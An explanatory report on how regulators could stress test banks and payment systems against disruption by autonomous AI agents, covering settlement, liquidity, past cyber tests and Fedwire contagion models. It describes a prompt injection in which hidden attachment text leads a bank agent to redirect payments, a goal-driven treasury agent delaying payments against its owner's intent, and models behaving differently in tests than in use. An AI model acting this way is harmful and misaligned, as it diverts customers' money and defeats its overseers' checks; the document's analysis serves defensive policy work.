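# Stress testing the financial system against disruption caused by autonomous AI agents

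## Stress tests, payment systems and AI agents

A stress test estimates what a severe but plausible event would do to a firm or to the financial system. Central banks and regulators have long used stress tests to judge whether banks could survive a deep recession or a market crash. More recently, they have also tested whether banks could keep essential services running through a cyber attack or a long computer outage. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a series of actions on their own, are another possible cause of disruption. An agent with permission to move money or place orders may do so on an outsider's instructions, or in a way its owner never wanted. How far the damage would spread depends a good deal on how banks pay one another.

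### How a large payment settles

Suppose a company buys a warehouse for £40 million. The company banks with Bank A and the seller with Bank B. The company's deposit is a debt that Bank A owes it, and Bank A does not keep a matching sum in a vault. To pay, the company sends Bank A an instruction. Bank A checks that the sender was authorised to give it, that the account holds enough money, and that the payment shows no signs of fraud or a sanctions breach. It then reduces the company's balance by £40 million.

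Bank B will not credit the seller on Bank A's promise alone, so Bank A must pay with something that Bank B accepts as final. Banks use reserves for this, which are the money they hold at the central bank. Bank A sends a message to the wholesale payment system, which banks use to settle large payments with one another (CHAPS in Britain, Fedwire in the United States). The system checks Bank A's account at the central bank and moves £40 million from it to Bank B's account. The payment is now final, and Bank B credits the seller.

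Systems of this type settle each payment in full as it arrives, instead of settling only the day's net difference in the evening. Bank B is therefore not left waiting for the morning's payments if the bank sending them fails that afternoon. But Bank A needs the full £40 million at the moment of payment, even if Bank B will send it £40 million an hour later.

Over a full day the payments can dwarf the reserves. Take some invented but convenient numbers: Bank A opens with £2 billion, sends £1 billion an hour for ten hours, and receives £1 billion an hour from other banks. It pays out £10 billion on a stock of £2 billion, because each incoming payment refills the account. If the incoming flow weakens, the time before the account is empty is

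time left = reserves ÷ (hourly outflow − hourly inflow).

If the banks that normally supply 40% of its receipts stop sending payments, Bank A's balance falls by £0.4 billion an hour and runs out in five hours. If all receipts stop, it runs out in two. Bank A can last longer by borrowing from the central bank during the day against collateral (assets it pledges as security). It can also delay its own payments, but that passes the shortage on to whoever was waiting for the money.

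### Short of cash, or insolvent

The warehouse payment did not make Bank A any poorer, because its reserves and its debt to its customer both fell by £40 million. A bank is insolvent when its debts exceed the value of its assets, and illiquid when it cannot make a payment due now, whatever its assets may be worth in the long run.

The two conditions are easy to tell apart in principle, but one can turn into the other within hours. Suppose a bank has assets of £100 billion. It holds £20 billion in reserves and government bonds, which it can turn into cash the same day, and £80 billion in loans that households and firms will repay over many years. It owes depositors £92 billion, so it is solvent, with £8 billion left over. That £8 billion is its capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors bear any.

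If depositors ask for £20 billion one morning, the bank can pay them. Beyond that it has to sell loans, and a buyer with one afternoon to inspect them will offer less than they are worth. If the loans sell for 70 pence in the pound, the bank loses about £0.43 billion for every £1 billion it raises. Withdrawals of roughly £38.7 billion would therefore wipe out its £8 billion of capital, leaving it insolvent even though it was sound that morning. It would probably fail well before then, because withdrawals are due immediately and almost nobody can complete the purchase of £27 billion of loans in a day. A central bank can lend against the loans instead, but it first has to value them and secure its legal claim, so its ability to lend in time depends heavily on whether the bank did that paperwork beforehand.

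Large-scale withdrawals usually mean a run, in which each depositor withdraws partly because others may. But an operational fault can cause the same shortage of cash even when all the bank's loans are sound. Outgoing payments go to the wrong place or incoming payments fail to arrive, and customers who see a frozen balance may start to doubt the bank's health.

### Stress tests and penetration tests

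The Bank of England's overview *Stress testing*, last updated in July 2026, distinguishes several types of exercise. Financial resilience tests cover banks, insurers and central counterparties (firms that stand between buyer and seller and guarantee that a trade completes). System-wide exploratory scenarios follow a shock through a particular market or the whole financial system. Cyber and operational resilience stress tests trace the effects of a disruption such as a cyber attack, and these come closest to what a test of AI agents would need.

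Stress tests follow much the same procedure whatever the shock. The authority writes a scenario, such as a large bank's payment system failing at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. The participating firms, or the authority using its own models, then estimate hour by hour who would fail to pay whom, how firms would respond, and how soon service would return. The authority compares the result with a standard it set in advance, such as an impact tolerance, which is the longest or largest disruption to a service that it will accept.

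In a penetration test, a firm hires specialists to attack its live systems, within agreed limits, and find weaknesses before criminals do. They might report that an outsider could reach the screen for releasing payments through a supplier's login, and the firm would then close that route. Stress testers assume that someone has already got in, or that the software has failed on its own, and examine what would happen next. A bank could do well in a penetration test because it is hard to break into, but badly in a stress test because a successful attack would leave it helpless for three days.

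There are good reasons to assume the failure rather than argue about its probability. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that stronger defences at firms are essential but insufficient. AI tools are uncovering many software flaws at once, and firms have to patch them quickly. If a firm is slow to install a supplier's patch, attackers can work backwards from the patch to the flaw. Patching in haste is also dangerous, and Breeden pointed to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted businesses in 2024 with no attacker involved. She wanted authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before, and to improve their tools for stress testing it. Even a thorough penetration test of one firm reveals little about disruption across several.

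### Compromised agents and misbehaving agents

Banks have automated payments for decades, mostly with software that follows fixed rules. The owner of an AI agent instead gives it a goal and a set of tools, which might include a mailbox, a customer database and a form for submitting payments. The model chooses an action, uses the result to choose the next, and continues until the task is complete. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives a modest example from BNY, a large American bank. When a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at two in the morning, New York time, about a transfer that has not settled, an agent can read the message and pull the records.

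A test should distinguish between two ways an agent like this can go wrong. In the first, the agent is compromised, meaning that an outsider has taken it over or misled it. Suppose a bank's agent handles queries about late transfers and also has permission to correct payment details. A fraudster sends it a query with an attachment that contains, in text no human reader would notice, an instruction to replace the recipient's account number and release the payment again. The model receives the bank's instructions and the attachment as the same kind of text, so it may act on the planted instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The fraudster needs no password because the agent already has the necessary access.

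A misbehaving agent acts against its owner's intention without outside interference. Suppose a bank's treasury department tells an agent to keep reserves above £1 billion at the lowest possible borrowing cost. The agent begins holding customers' payments until late afternoon, which serves that goal very well, although the bank wanted its payments to leave on time. Security staff would find no intrusion because the agent used valid permissions, and each delayed payment would look ordinary on its own.

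The cause of a disruption matters for the scenario because it affects timing, spread and repair. An attacker can pick the worst hour and the most damaging target, and the bank can start its recovery by shutting the attacker out. When an agent misbehaves, there is no attacker to shut out, and the same fault may appear at every bank that gave the same model similar instructions. This is an example of correlated action, in which many agents do the same thing at the same time because they share a model, data, instructions or a fault.

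No one can yet estimate how often either failure would occur in a bank, but there is some evidence behind the concern. The November summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as further illustration of how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. If so, a clean trial before release does not prove that a model will behave well afterwards, which is another reason to plan for the failure itself.

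Agents can also cause trouble while doing what their owners want. If thousands of savers each have an agent that moves their money to the safest or best-paying account, the agents could empty a bank after bad news faster than human customers would. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole system, raised this possibility in November. Widespread use of agents could make deposits and investments move faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond.

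### Where financial firms use agents in late 2026

The broadest international survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It covered 628 organisations, of which 352 were financial firms and the rest AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, the industry's term for autonomous AI agents, but this includes 29% that were still running pilots and only 23% at a more mature stage. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Digital Today, so these figures are ageing.

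For Britain there are newer numbers. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms completed the full survey. Some 80% of them had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The regulators also asked how much the agents may do, and a firm could report more than one level:

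| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Agents for coding and office productivity were the most common.

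Other surveys report much more autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to Banking Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms it covered, against the British 2%. The samples differ, but the word "autonomy" probably accounts for much of the gap. If it includes any agent that can act within set rules, the comparable British figure is at least 46%. For a stress test, counting agents is less useful than measuring what they are permitted to do without a person's approval, and with how much money.

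Trading firms appear cautious about autonomous AI. Breeden said in June that they mostly used it for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report from November. Banks are nonetheless promoting agents for treasury and trading work, and a June KPMG survey reported in PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) found that 51% of banks were piloting agents of some kind.

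Breeden said consumers and merchants have mainly used agents for recommendations while people still execute the payments, but technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that step. In October, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside agents cannot move their customers' money, though authorised connections may still read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

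Some customers already use outside AI agents in their accounts without their bank's or broker's permission. Schwab was blocking one such agent, Meta's Muse, dozens of times a week. Days later, PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) relayed news reports that major American banks were finding and removing outside agents that were already taking actions inside accounts. A survey of the agents banks themselves have deployed would miss these. The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, so a scenario in which they disrupt payments at several large banks at once describes an approaching danger more than a present one. The FCA expects that danger to keep getting closer. In late November, Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) summarised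 guidance in which the regulator observed that firms were moving from experiments to deployment. The regulator was most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

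## Choosing the kind of test and the pass mark

The designer of a stress test has to decide early whether to measure how much money a bank would lose or how long it would be unable to operate. Baudino (2026) compared recent cyber tests in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The paper describes an approach to each measurement. An authority can add a cyber attack to an ordinary financial stress test and count the losses, or it can assume that an attack has already knocked out a bank's systems and examine how the bank responds and recovers.

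### Counting losses or restoring service

The Bank of England's 2025 capital test is a typical stress test. According to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*, the Bank tested the seven largest and most systemic UK banks and building societies against deep recessions at home and abroad, large falls in asset prices, higher global interest rates and heavy misconduct costs. The aim is to find out whether they would have enough capital left after the losses. This kind of test would treat a cyber attack, or an AI agent paying the wrong people, as another cost.

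Each bank's result is then a number that the authority can compare with a minimum and with other banks' results. Designers can test liquidity in a similar way by having the attack trigger a cash shortage, which is closer to how an operational failure would hurt a sound bank. The difficulty is that, as Baudino notes, attempts to quantify losses from cyber attacks have produced only modest figures. Serious attacks are fairly rare, victims do not always disclose the damage, and indirect costs are particularly hard to estimate.

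In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which failed immediately. The failure affected all its branches and a significant share of its 5.2 million customers, and the bank was later fined £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024). A fine of that size would use up 0.6% of the £8 billion of capital held by the invented bank of the previous section. TSB had other costs too, but a loss ten times as large as the fine would still leave the invented bank with £7.5 billion, and that capital would not restore customers' access to their money.

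Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025), two Bank of England directors, also wrote in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, a letter to financial firms, that capital absorbs losses but does not address the disruption itself. Ready cash is more useful when transactions fail to settle, because the customers who expected the money still have to make their own payments.

In an operational test, participants usually work through the scenario on paper. They describe who would make decisions, which services would stop, what workarounds they would use and how long recovery would take. This can reveal problems that a balance sheet would not show, for instance that a bank's plan to process payments by hand relies on a connection that its security team would cut in the first ten minutes.

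However, the answers are mostly descriptive, so an authority cannot add them together. Banks also have some room to present themselves favourably. Baudino warns that their estimated recovery times may simply match the targets they had already set, and she wants authorities to be able to challenge those estimates. A paper exercise lasting months also gives people much more time to think than an actual attack would.

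For agents, the operational approach is the better place to start, because most of the damage to the payment system would come from interrupted service and other banks' reactions to it. The financial approach is still useful, since the length of the outage and the value of the unsent payments are the inputs a liquidity model needs.

### One bank at a time, or all together

Baudino also distinguishes tests of individual firms from tests of the whole system. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, tested individual banks in 2024. Each bank assumed that an attack had hit its own systems and that the rest of the industry was working normally. The Bank of England instead gives participants a common shock in one market and brings them together in workshops to compare their responses. A Danish test combined elements of both.

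| Test | Participants | What they had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2022 | Systemic and smaller firms, voluntarily | An attacker with an insider's help changes payee details at two firms at once |
| Bank of England, 2024 | Banks that provide settlement services, with insurers and building societies as their customers, voluntarily | An attack corrupts settlement data, in three versions: suspected, confirmed and longer-lasting |
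| ECB, 2024 | 109 banks, 28 of them in more depth | All preventive measures fail and an attack severely affects the databases of each bank's core systems |
| Danish Financial Supervisory Authority, reported 2024 | Four banks and three data centres | Wrong amounts appear in accounts, then a key technology supplier goes down for at least a week |
| Bank of England, 2026 (CORST26) | Systemic firms invited in rotation, voluntarily | A cloud provider and other third parties suffer disruption |

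The ECB's design is manageable with more than a hundred banks, and it lets supervisors identify those that would take too long to recover. But it is poorly suited to correlated action, because a bank that assumes the others are healthy can plan to borrow from them, or to call in an emergency contractor that they would also need. If one fault in a widely used model disabled agents at six banks, those plans would fail together. An agent test therefore needs a common shock, even if supervisors also want a score for each bank.

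### What the cyber tests have found

The Bank of England's 2022 test comes closest to the case of a compromised agent. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which an attacker redirected retail payments with the help of a malicious insider, and staff confirmed the attack outside business hours. Replacing the insider with an agent that has permission to correct payment details would require few other changes to the scenario.

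The test showed that firms needed other ways to send payments and ways to help customers whose payments did not arrive. A bank could reroute payments through another system, provided it had tried this at scale and the second system had enough capacity. It could also hand out emergency cash or extend overdrafts. To restart normal service, it would need a trustworthy record of who should be paid what, and the payment system itself would often be the best source. Breeden and Mackinnon also urged firms to work out in advance who could make decisions at night or at a weekend if the industry's committees were too slow.

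In 2024 the Bank turned to wholesale services, where the individual sums are larger and harder to reroute. Some participants chose to process no transactions during the disruption, because each one processed by hand would make the records harder to reconcile afterwards. This was convenient for them but could leave important markets without settlement. Others had not tested all their available workarounds. The banks providing the service could lend to customers who were waiting for money, but did not know enough about those customers' finances to say whether the banks could meet the demand for loans in a longer incident.

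Disconnection was a particular problem. A bank under attack may cut its links to the payment system, or other firms may cut their links to the bank, to keep the infection from spreading. Once that happens, no transactions can go through, even by hand. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggested that firms explore a reduced connection that would limit the danger and still carry the most important payments.

In the first phase of the Danish scenario, customers saw incorrect amounts going into and out of their accounts, and the banks had to find out why while continuing to serve them. A disruption caused by a misbehaving agent could well start the same way. In the second phase, a supplier of critical computing came under attack, and the banks were not allowed to assume that they could restore the systems themselves. The lessons Baudino describes include making conservative assumptions about recovery time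 and running the scenario long enough for the damage to build up.

CORST26, the 2026 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, concerns suppliers. The Bank of England launched it in April 2026, aligned it with SIMEX26, the financial sector's two-yearly crisis exercise, and plans to publish findings in summer 2027, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Cloud companies and other unregulated institutions can join such tests as observers and advisers. The focus on suppliers is understandable, as more than 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to Mondaq's *Cyber resilience in financial services*. It is also relevant to agents, because many of them rely on models that run in a few companies' data centres. A failure there would probably stop agents at many banks from working. Testing for such a failure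 would reveal much less about agents that keep working but do the wrong thing.

The ECB said little in public about its results except that there was "room for improvement" (Finextra, *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*). Banks had response and recovery plans, but these had weaknesses. Supervisors visited the 28 banks in the smaller group to check their answers.

*Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta, Kok and colleagues, 2026) studied the ECB's cyber test as a remedy for underinvestment in security. A bank pays the whole cost of its own security while other banks share the benefit, so it may spend less than would be best for the system. After the test, banks that had previously underinvested raised their spending by significantly more than the others. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) reports that the increases were concentrated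 among banks under closer oversight, including on-site inspections, and that banks under lighter scrutiny showed no significant change. The ECB imposed no extra capital requirements and published no individual results. More spending does not guarantee faster recovery, and banks under close oversight may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the finding casts some doubt on voluntary exercises in which nobody inspects the answers.

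### The pass mark for payments

Neither the Bank of England nor the ECB ran these tests as pass-or-fail exercises, but the Bank does have a standard for judging the results. In March 2021 its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) set an impact tolerance for critical payments, under which the financial system should be able to complete them by the end of the value date, the day a payment is due. According to the Bank's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* for that month, the committee wanted to identify the point at which disruption could start to cause material economic damage. It chose the value date partly because the industry already understood the term. The deadline was also consistent with international standards for payment systems and similar infrastructure, which call for critical operations to resume within two hours of a cyber disruption and for settlement to finish the same day.

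The FPC acknowledged from the start that rushing to meet the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it, for example when data were corrupted. After the 2022 test it added a second exception, for cases where a firm cannot restore its service until another organisation, such as a payment system operator, has recovered. In either case the firm should already have prepared, tested and paid for other ways of limiting the damage. The Bank of England's *FPC Summary and Record March 2023* (2023) also extended the tolerance from cyber incidents to all operational disruption, so it covers a failure caused by an agent whether or not there was an attacker.

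The FPC did not formally define a breach in either decision, but its wording suggests a judgement in two steps. The first is whether the bank makes its critical payments on time. Suppose a payment system closes at 6 p.m. A bank that goes down at 10 a.m. and returns at 3 p.m. stays within the tolerance if it clears its queue of critical payments by 6 p.m. A bank that is down for only two hours, from 5 p.m. to 7 p.m., misses the deadline.

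If a bank misses the deadline, the authority has to ask whether meeting it would have been harmful or impossible, and how well the bank's fallback protected everyone else. The FPC wanted firms to prevent shortages of cash and losses at other institutions, disruption to other institutions' services, and a loss of confidence that interrupts vital services. A bank with no fallback falls short of the FPC's expectations even if it had an excellent reason for being late.

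Most participants in the 2024 test lacked a mature understanding of this tolerance, and of how a disruption to their services could create financial instability. Mackinnon and Benjamin found the participants' modelling and recovery capabilities mature, but did not say what caused the gap. It may be partly that the tolerance requires a bank to weigh its own lateness against harm to the whole system, while firms have traditionally concentrated on their own resilience, as Baudino observes. A lack of information may also contribute. A payments manager deciding at 4 p.m. whether to release doubtful payments cannot see which other banks are about to run short, and the 2024 test showed that the manager may not even know how much cash the bank's own customers need.

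Some participants also thought that the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting one customer's payment ahead of another's. The FCA has since said that a bank that rigidly processes payments in order of arrival, without regard to the wider effect, is more likely to break the rules than one that prioritises payments important for financial stability. Before that clarification, a cautious bank could have thought that the tolerance conflicted with the conduct rules.

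### What a deadline leaves out

A deadline suits an outage, where the harm comes from payments not being made. When data are corrupted, payments may be made on time but to the wrong accounts. Bank A from the previous section sends £1 billion an hour for ten hours. Suppose a compromised agent has altered payee details overnight so that 0.5% of payments, by value, go to the wrong accounts, and staff notice after five hours. Bank A would have sent £25 million to the wrong recipients, even though every payment was on time. Because wholesale payments are final, the bank would have to ask the recipients to return the money.

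The staff still have £5 billion to send. If they hold it until they have checked the records, many payments will miss the value date and other banks will be short of funds. If they send it unchecked, they can expect to lose another £25 million. The FPC's exception allows them to wait, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly they should check or when they should resume payments.

An agent can also do damage while meeting the deadline every day. The treasury agent described earlier would still complete every delayed payment by the end of the value date, so its bank would stay within the tolerance. But if agents at the banks that supply 40% of Bank A's receipts delayed payments in the same way, Bank A would run out of reserves after five hours. A payment that arrived in the ninth hour would be four hours too late to prevent this, even though it met the FPC's deadline.

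The clock for an outage runs from when service stops until it returns, so it never starts if an agent is issuing bad instructions through a working system. If a bank restores the agent's permissions along with its systems from a backup, the bad instructions may resume just as the bank reports that it has recovered. Participants in the 2024 test feared that getting a third party to confirm it was safe to reconnect could take longer than the tolerance allowed. Confirming this could be even harder after an agent misbehaves, because there is no intrusion to find.

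A designer can keep the FPC's deadline and add other limits. One could cap the value of wrong payments a bank may send before it stops them. Another could limit how long an agent can keep acting after its first wrong action. The treasury agent's case would need a limit on the shortage that one bank's delays may cause at another during the day. The authority would have to choose the figures, and it would need records of what each agent did, which a test concerned only with restoring service might not require.

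### Whether AI needs a test of its own

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the British MPs on the Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. The tests were meant to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The MPs accused both regulators and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the economy to "serious harm", Claims Journal (2026) reported. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI by then. The MPs also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties, which would let regulators set standards for their services to finance. The committee cannot enforce its recommendations,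 according to HFW's *AI in financial services*.

The MPs' case is strongest on preparation and time. The Bank's cyber scenarios have dealt with corrupted data and failed suppliers. A bank can respond to either without finding out which of its agents share a model, what they may do without approval, or who can switch them off. An AI test would force it to find out, and the ECB's experience suggests that banks respond to close examination. The tests are also slow. The 2024 test began in the spring and its findings appeared in July 2025. CORST26 will take about as long. If the Bank keeps to one test every two years, the next would start in 2028 and its findings would come out in 2029.

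In a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" charge. According to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, the Bank was already running scenario analysis and simulations, and working with authorities abroad on how AI agents might affect trading. It was particularly concerned about herding, in which many agents sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* (2026), Breeden said the analysis would help the Bank's broader stress tests, including the system-wide ones, cover a wide range of plausible AI outcomes. She therefore promised to bring AI into existing tests, but did not commit the Bank to a separate one.

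There is a good argument for this approach. AI could harm the financial system through a collapse in technology shares, a cyber attack, the failure of a supplier or a rush of automated selling. These events affect different firms and need different models, and the Bank already has a type of test that suits each. An operational test can also teach firms much the same lessons about recovery whatever caused the outage. Such exercises take months and occupy specialists whom banks and authorities cannot easily spare. The FPC also still judged firms' use of agents too limited to pose a systemic risk, so participants in an AI test would have had to guess at much of what they reported.

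The Bank is probably right that a single test of "AI" would be a muddle. But the complaint about time still stands, because the FPC warned in April that the risks could rise rapidly. The Bank could move faster with little extra work. In 2024 it gave participants variations that replaced particular assumptions in the main scenario, so they did not have to repeat the whole exercise. It could do the same with agents by asking participants in a test of a supplier's failure to answer a second set of questions, in which the supplier's agents stay online and keep sending payments on bad instructions.

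Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, welcomed the Bank's reply "to some extent" but was more critical of the Treasury, which had not yet designated any critical third parties. Later in the year, the trade body UK Finance reported that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational testing, with an emphasis on several firms failing at once and having less time to respond.

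In October, the Bank of England was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide exploratory scenario, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). A second source said the Bank had not decided, and a third said there were other candidates. The current exercise, on private markets, is due to finish in 2027. It already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to the technology's development, but these are shocks to investors in AI and do not involve an AI agent doing anything wrong.

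## Modelling a payment outage that spreads between banks

Any test of AI agents in the payment system needs an estimate of how far one bank's outage would spread. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses an influential method. It takes a year of real payments, removes those that a stricken bank would have failed to send, and counts how many other banks would have ended the day short of reserves.

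### The model step by step

The payments went through Fedwire in 2018. Banks sent about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and five of them sent close to half of it. The median participant sent less than $1 million. The economists had the time of each payment and every bank's end-of-day reserves. They counted damage only among institutions whose total assets they knew, which accounted for about half of Fedwire's participants and three-quarters of its payments.

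The first step is to choose a bank to hit and assume that it sends no payments all day but still receives them. A bank can receive payments while its computers are down because Fedwire moves the money as soon as it gets the sender's request, and the recipient does not have to do anything. The bank's account therefore fills with money that it cannot pass on. The economists call such a bank a "liquidity black hole".

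Something similar happened on 11 September 2001. According to Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System*, American banks then held only $13 billion of reserves overnight and sent more than $1.6 trillion a day, so each dollar changed hands about 125 times. When several large banks in New York stopped operating, they could not pass on the money that others paid them, and the Federal Reserve had to supply more reserves.

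The next step is to recalculate every other bank's reserves at the end of the day:

closing balance in the scenario = actual closing balance − payments received that day from the hit bank.

A bank counts as impaired if this balance is below a threshold based on its own recent history:

threshold = average closing balance over the past 30 days − 2 × standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much the balance usually varies from day to day. Suppose a bank's closing balance has averaged $20 billion with a standard deviation of $2 billion, which puts the threshold at $16 billion. On the day of the scenario it actually closed with $19 billion, having received $4 billion from the bank that the economists assume was hit. Without that money it would have closed with $15 billion, so it counts as impaired.

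A bank that is impaired in this sense may still be able to make payments for some time; the one in the example has $15 billion left. The economists could not observe how low each bank would let its reserves fall, so they used an unusually low balance as a sign of trouble. Their results are best read as the share of banks that would have reason to worry.

### An outage at one large bank

On average, an outage at one of the five most active banks impaired 6% of institutions. Many of those were very large, because the biggest banks mostly pay one another, so the impaired share weighted by assets was 38%. *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the journal version of the article, gave the weighted average as 31%.

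The working paper's 38% and the published 31% may differ because only the 38% includes the bank hit first. According to the working paper's introduction, the 38% excludes that bank. But a later section, on longer outages, gives the first-day share without it as only "more than 30 percent", which fits the published figure. 31% is therefore the safer figure for the harm done to other banks.

Results varied widely around either average. In the working paper, the share of assets at impaired banks ranged from 22% to 55%, depending on which of the five banks was hit. On the worst days, close to half of the network was impaired, even excluding the bank that was hit.

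Longer outages were much worse, with the impaired share reaching almost 60% by the fifth day. By then 37% of institutions had a balance below zero, which is far more serious than being impaired. The money needed to bring every impaired bank back to its threshold rose from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth. These figures assume that the other banks keep paying as usual for five days and that no authority steps in, so they are more useful for estimating how much help the central bank might have to provide than as a forecast.

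### When other banks hold back payments

In the first version of the model, the other banks keep paying whatever happens to their reserves. In a second version, they can hoard liquidity, which means holding back payments to preserve their reserves. The economists calculated each bank's running deficit, the amount it had sent so far that day minus the amount it had received, and found the largest deficit it reached at any minute of 2018. If the outage pushes a bank past that figure, it stops sending for the rest of the day. Other banks then receive less, and some pass their own limits and stop too. The number of hoarders climbs towards the afternoon, when payments are normally heaviest.

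Hoarding had little effect on the number of impaired banks. It raised the average impact by only about 1%, because it protects one bank's balance by leaving another's lower. The effect on payments was larger, with between 5% and 35% of the day's payments by value never sent, including those of the hit bank.

Forgone payments can reach more than 2.5 times daily GDP, according to the published abstract. In slides for a 2020 conference, Eisenbach and colleagues put the average at 75% of daily GDP, excluding payments by the bank that was hit. American GDP was about $20 trillion in 2018, or roughly $80 billion for each day that Fedwire was open, so 2.5 times daily GDP is about $200 billion. That is around 7% of what Fedwire carries in a day.

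The comparison with GDP probably overstates the damage. GDP counts only newly produced goods and services, whereas most of the withheld payments were transfers between banks, which send the same reserves back and forth many times a day. The economy would not lose two and a half days of output, though a supplier waiting to be paid might still be in serious trouble.

The hoarding rule is crude. A bank starts hoarding only when its deficit is worse than at any other time in the year, which understates hoarding because a treasurer who had heard rumours of an attack would probably act much sooner. The bank then stops every payment, including urgent ones that a real bank would try hard to make, so this part of the rule overstates hoarding. The 2018 data cannot be used to determine which simplification matters more.

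### How few small banks it takes

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and looks for the smallest event that would cause it. Eisenbach and colleagues defined failure as the impairment of one of the five most active banks. For each of 250 days, they looked for the smallest group of less active banks whose outage would have impaired one of those five.

| Banks that could be hit | Days on which some group was enough | Median number of banks needed on those days |
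|---|---|---|
| Domestic, assets under $10 billion | 23 of 250 | 5 |
| Domestic, $10 billion to $50 billion | 101 of 250 | 3 |
| Under $10 billion, including US branches of foreign banks | 180 of 250 | 2 |
| $10 billion to $50 billion, including those branches | 250 of 250 | 1 |

An outage at a group of small banks can push the big bank over its threshold, but on nine days in ten no group of domestic banks with under $10 billion in assets each would have done so. Groups that included foreign branches could do it more often because those branches send very large payments for their size. On some days the big bank was also close to its threshold, so a small loss of receipts could push it over. An attacker would have had to pick the right banks on the right day, which the economists could do only because they had the full record of payments.

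The result is still a good reason not to choose test participants by assets alone. Supervisors watch the largest banks most closely, but a test limited to those banks would miss a foreign branch whose outage could drain one of them of liquidity. The banks affected by a fault in a widely used AI agent would not be selected to cause the most damage, but there could be far more than two or three of them.

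### Attacks in bad markets

An attacker with some knowledge of the payment system could do more harm by choosing the date. In the 2018 data, an attack on a day with predictably heavy payments, such as large seasonal flows, had an 11% greater effect than one on an average day. The increase was 25% on a day when the target was sending unusually large sums, and 63% on the worst day.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, tested whether market turmoil has the same effect by running the model on 2020, when the pandemic caused a financial panic. In late February and early March, an outage at one of the five largest banks would have had about 50% more impact than in the rest of the year. At the peak, it would have impaired around 60% of the network, compared with an average of about 40%. These shares are weighted by payments instead of assets, so they can't be compared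 directly with the 31%.

In the version of the model with hoarding, forgone payments in March 2020 were nearly three times those in other months. The main reason is that investors trade more when they are frightened, and every trade has to be paid for. The five largest banks normally sent payments worth about four times their reserves in a day, but in March 2020 they sent almost six times. Their share of all payments also grew by about three percentage points, and banks began sending payments later in the day.

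Attacks may also be more likely when markets are in trouble. Criminals who demand a ransom may expect victims to pay more during a panic, and a war can both upset markets and lead to cyber attacks. A test that treats the outage and the market shock as unrelated would therefore underestimate the chance of both happening together. A panic may also put agents in situations nobody has tested them in, so misbehaviour by agents could be more common at such times too, though the 2025 paper did not study this.

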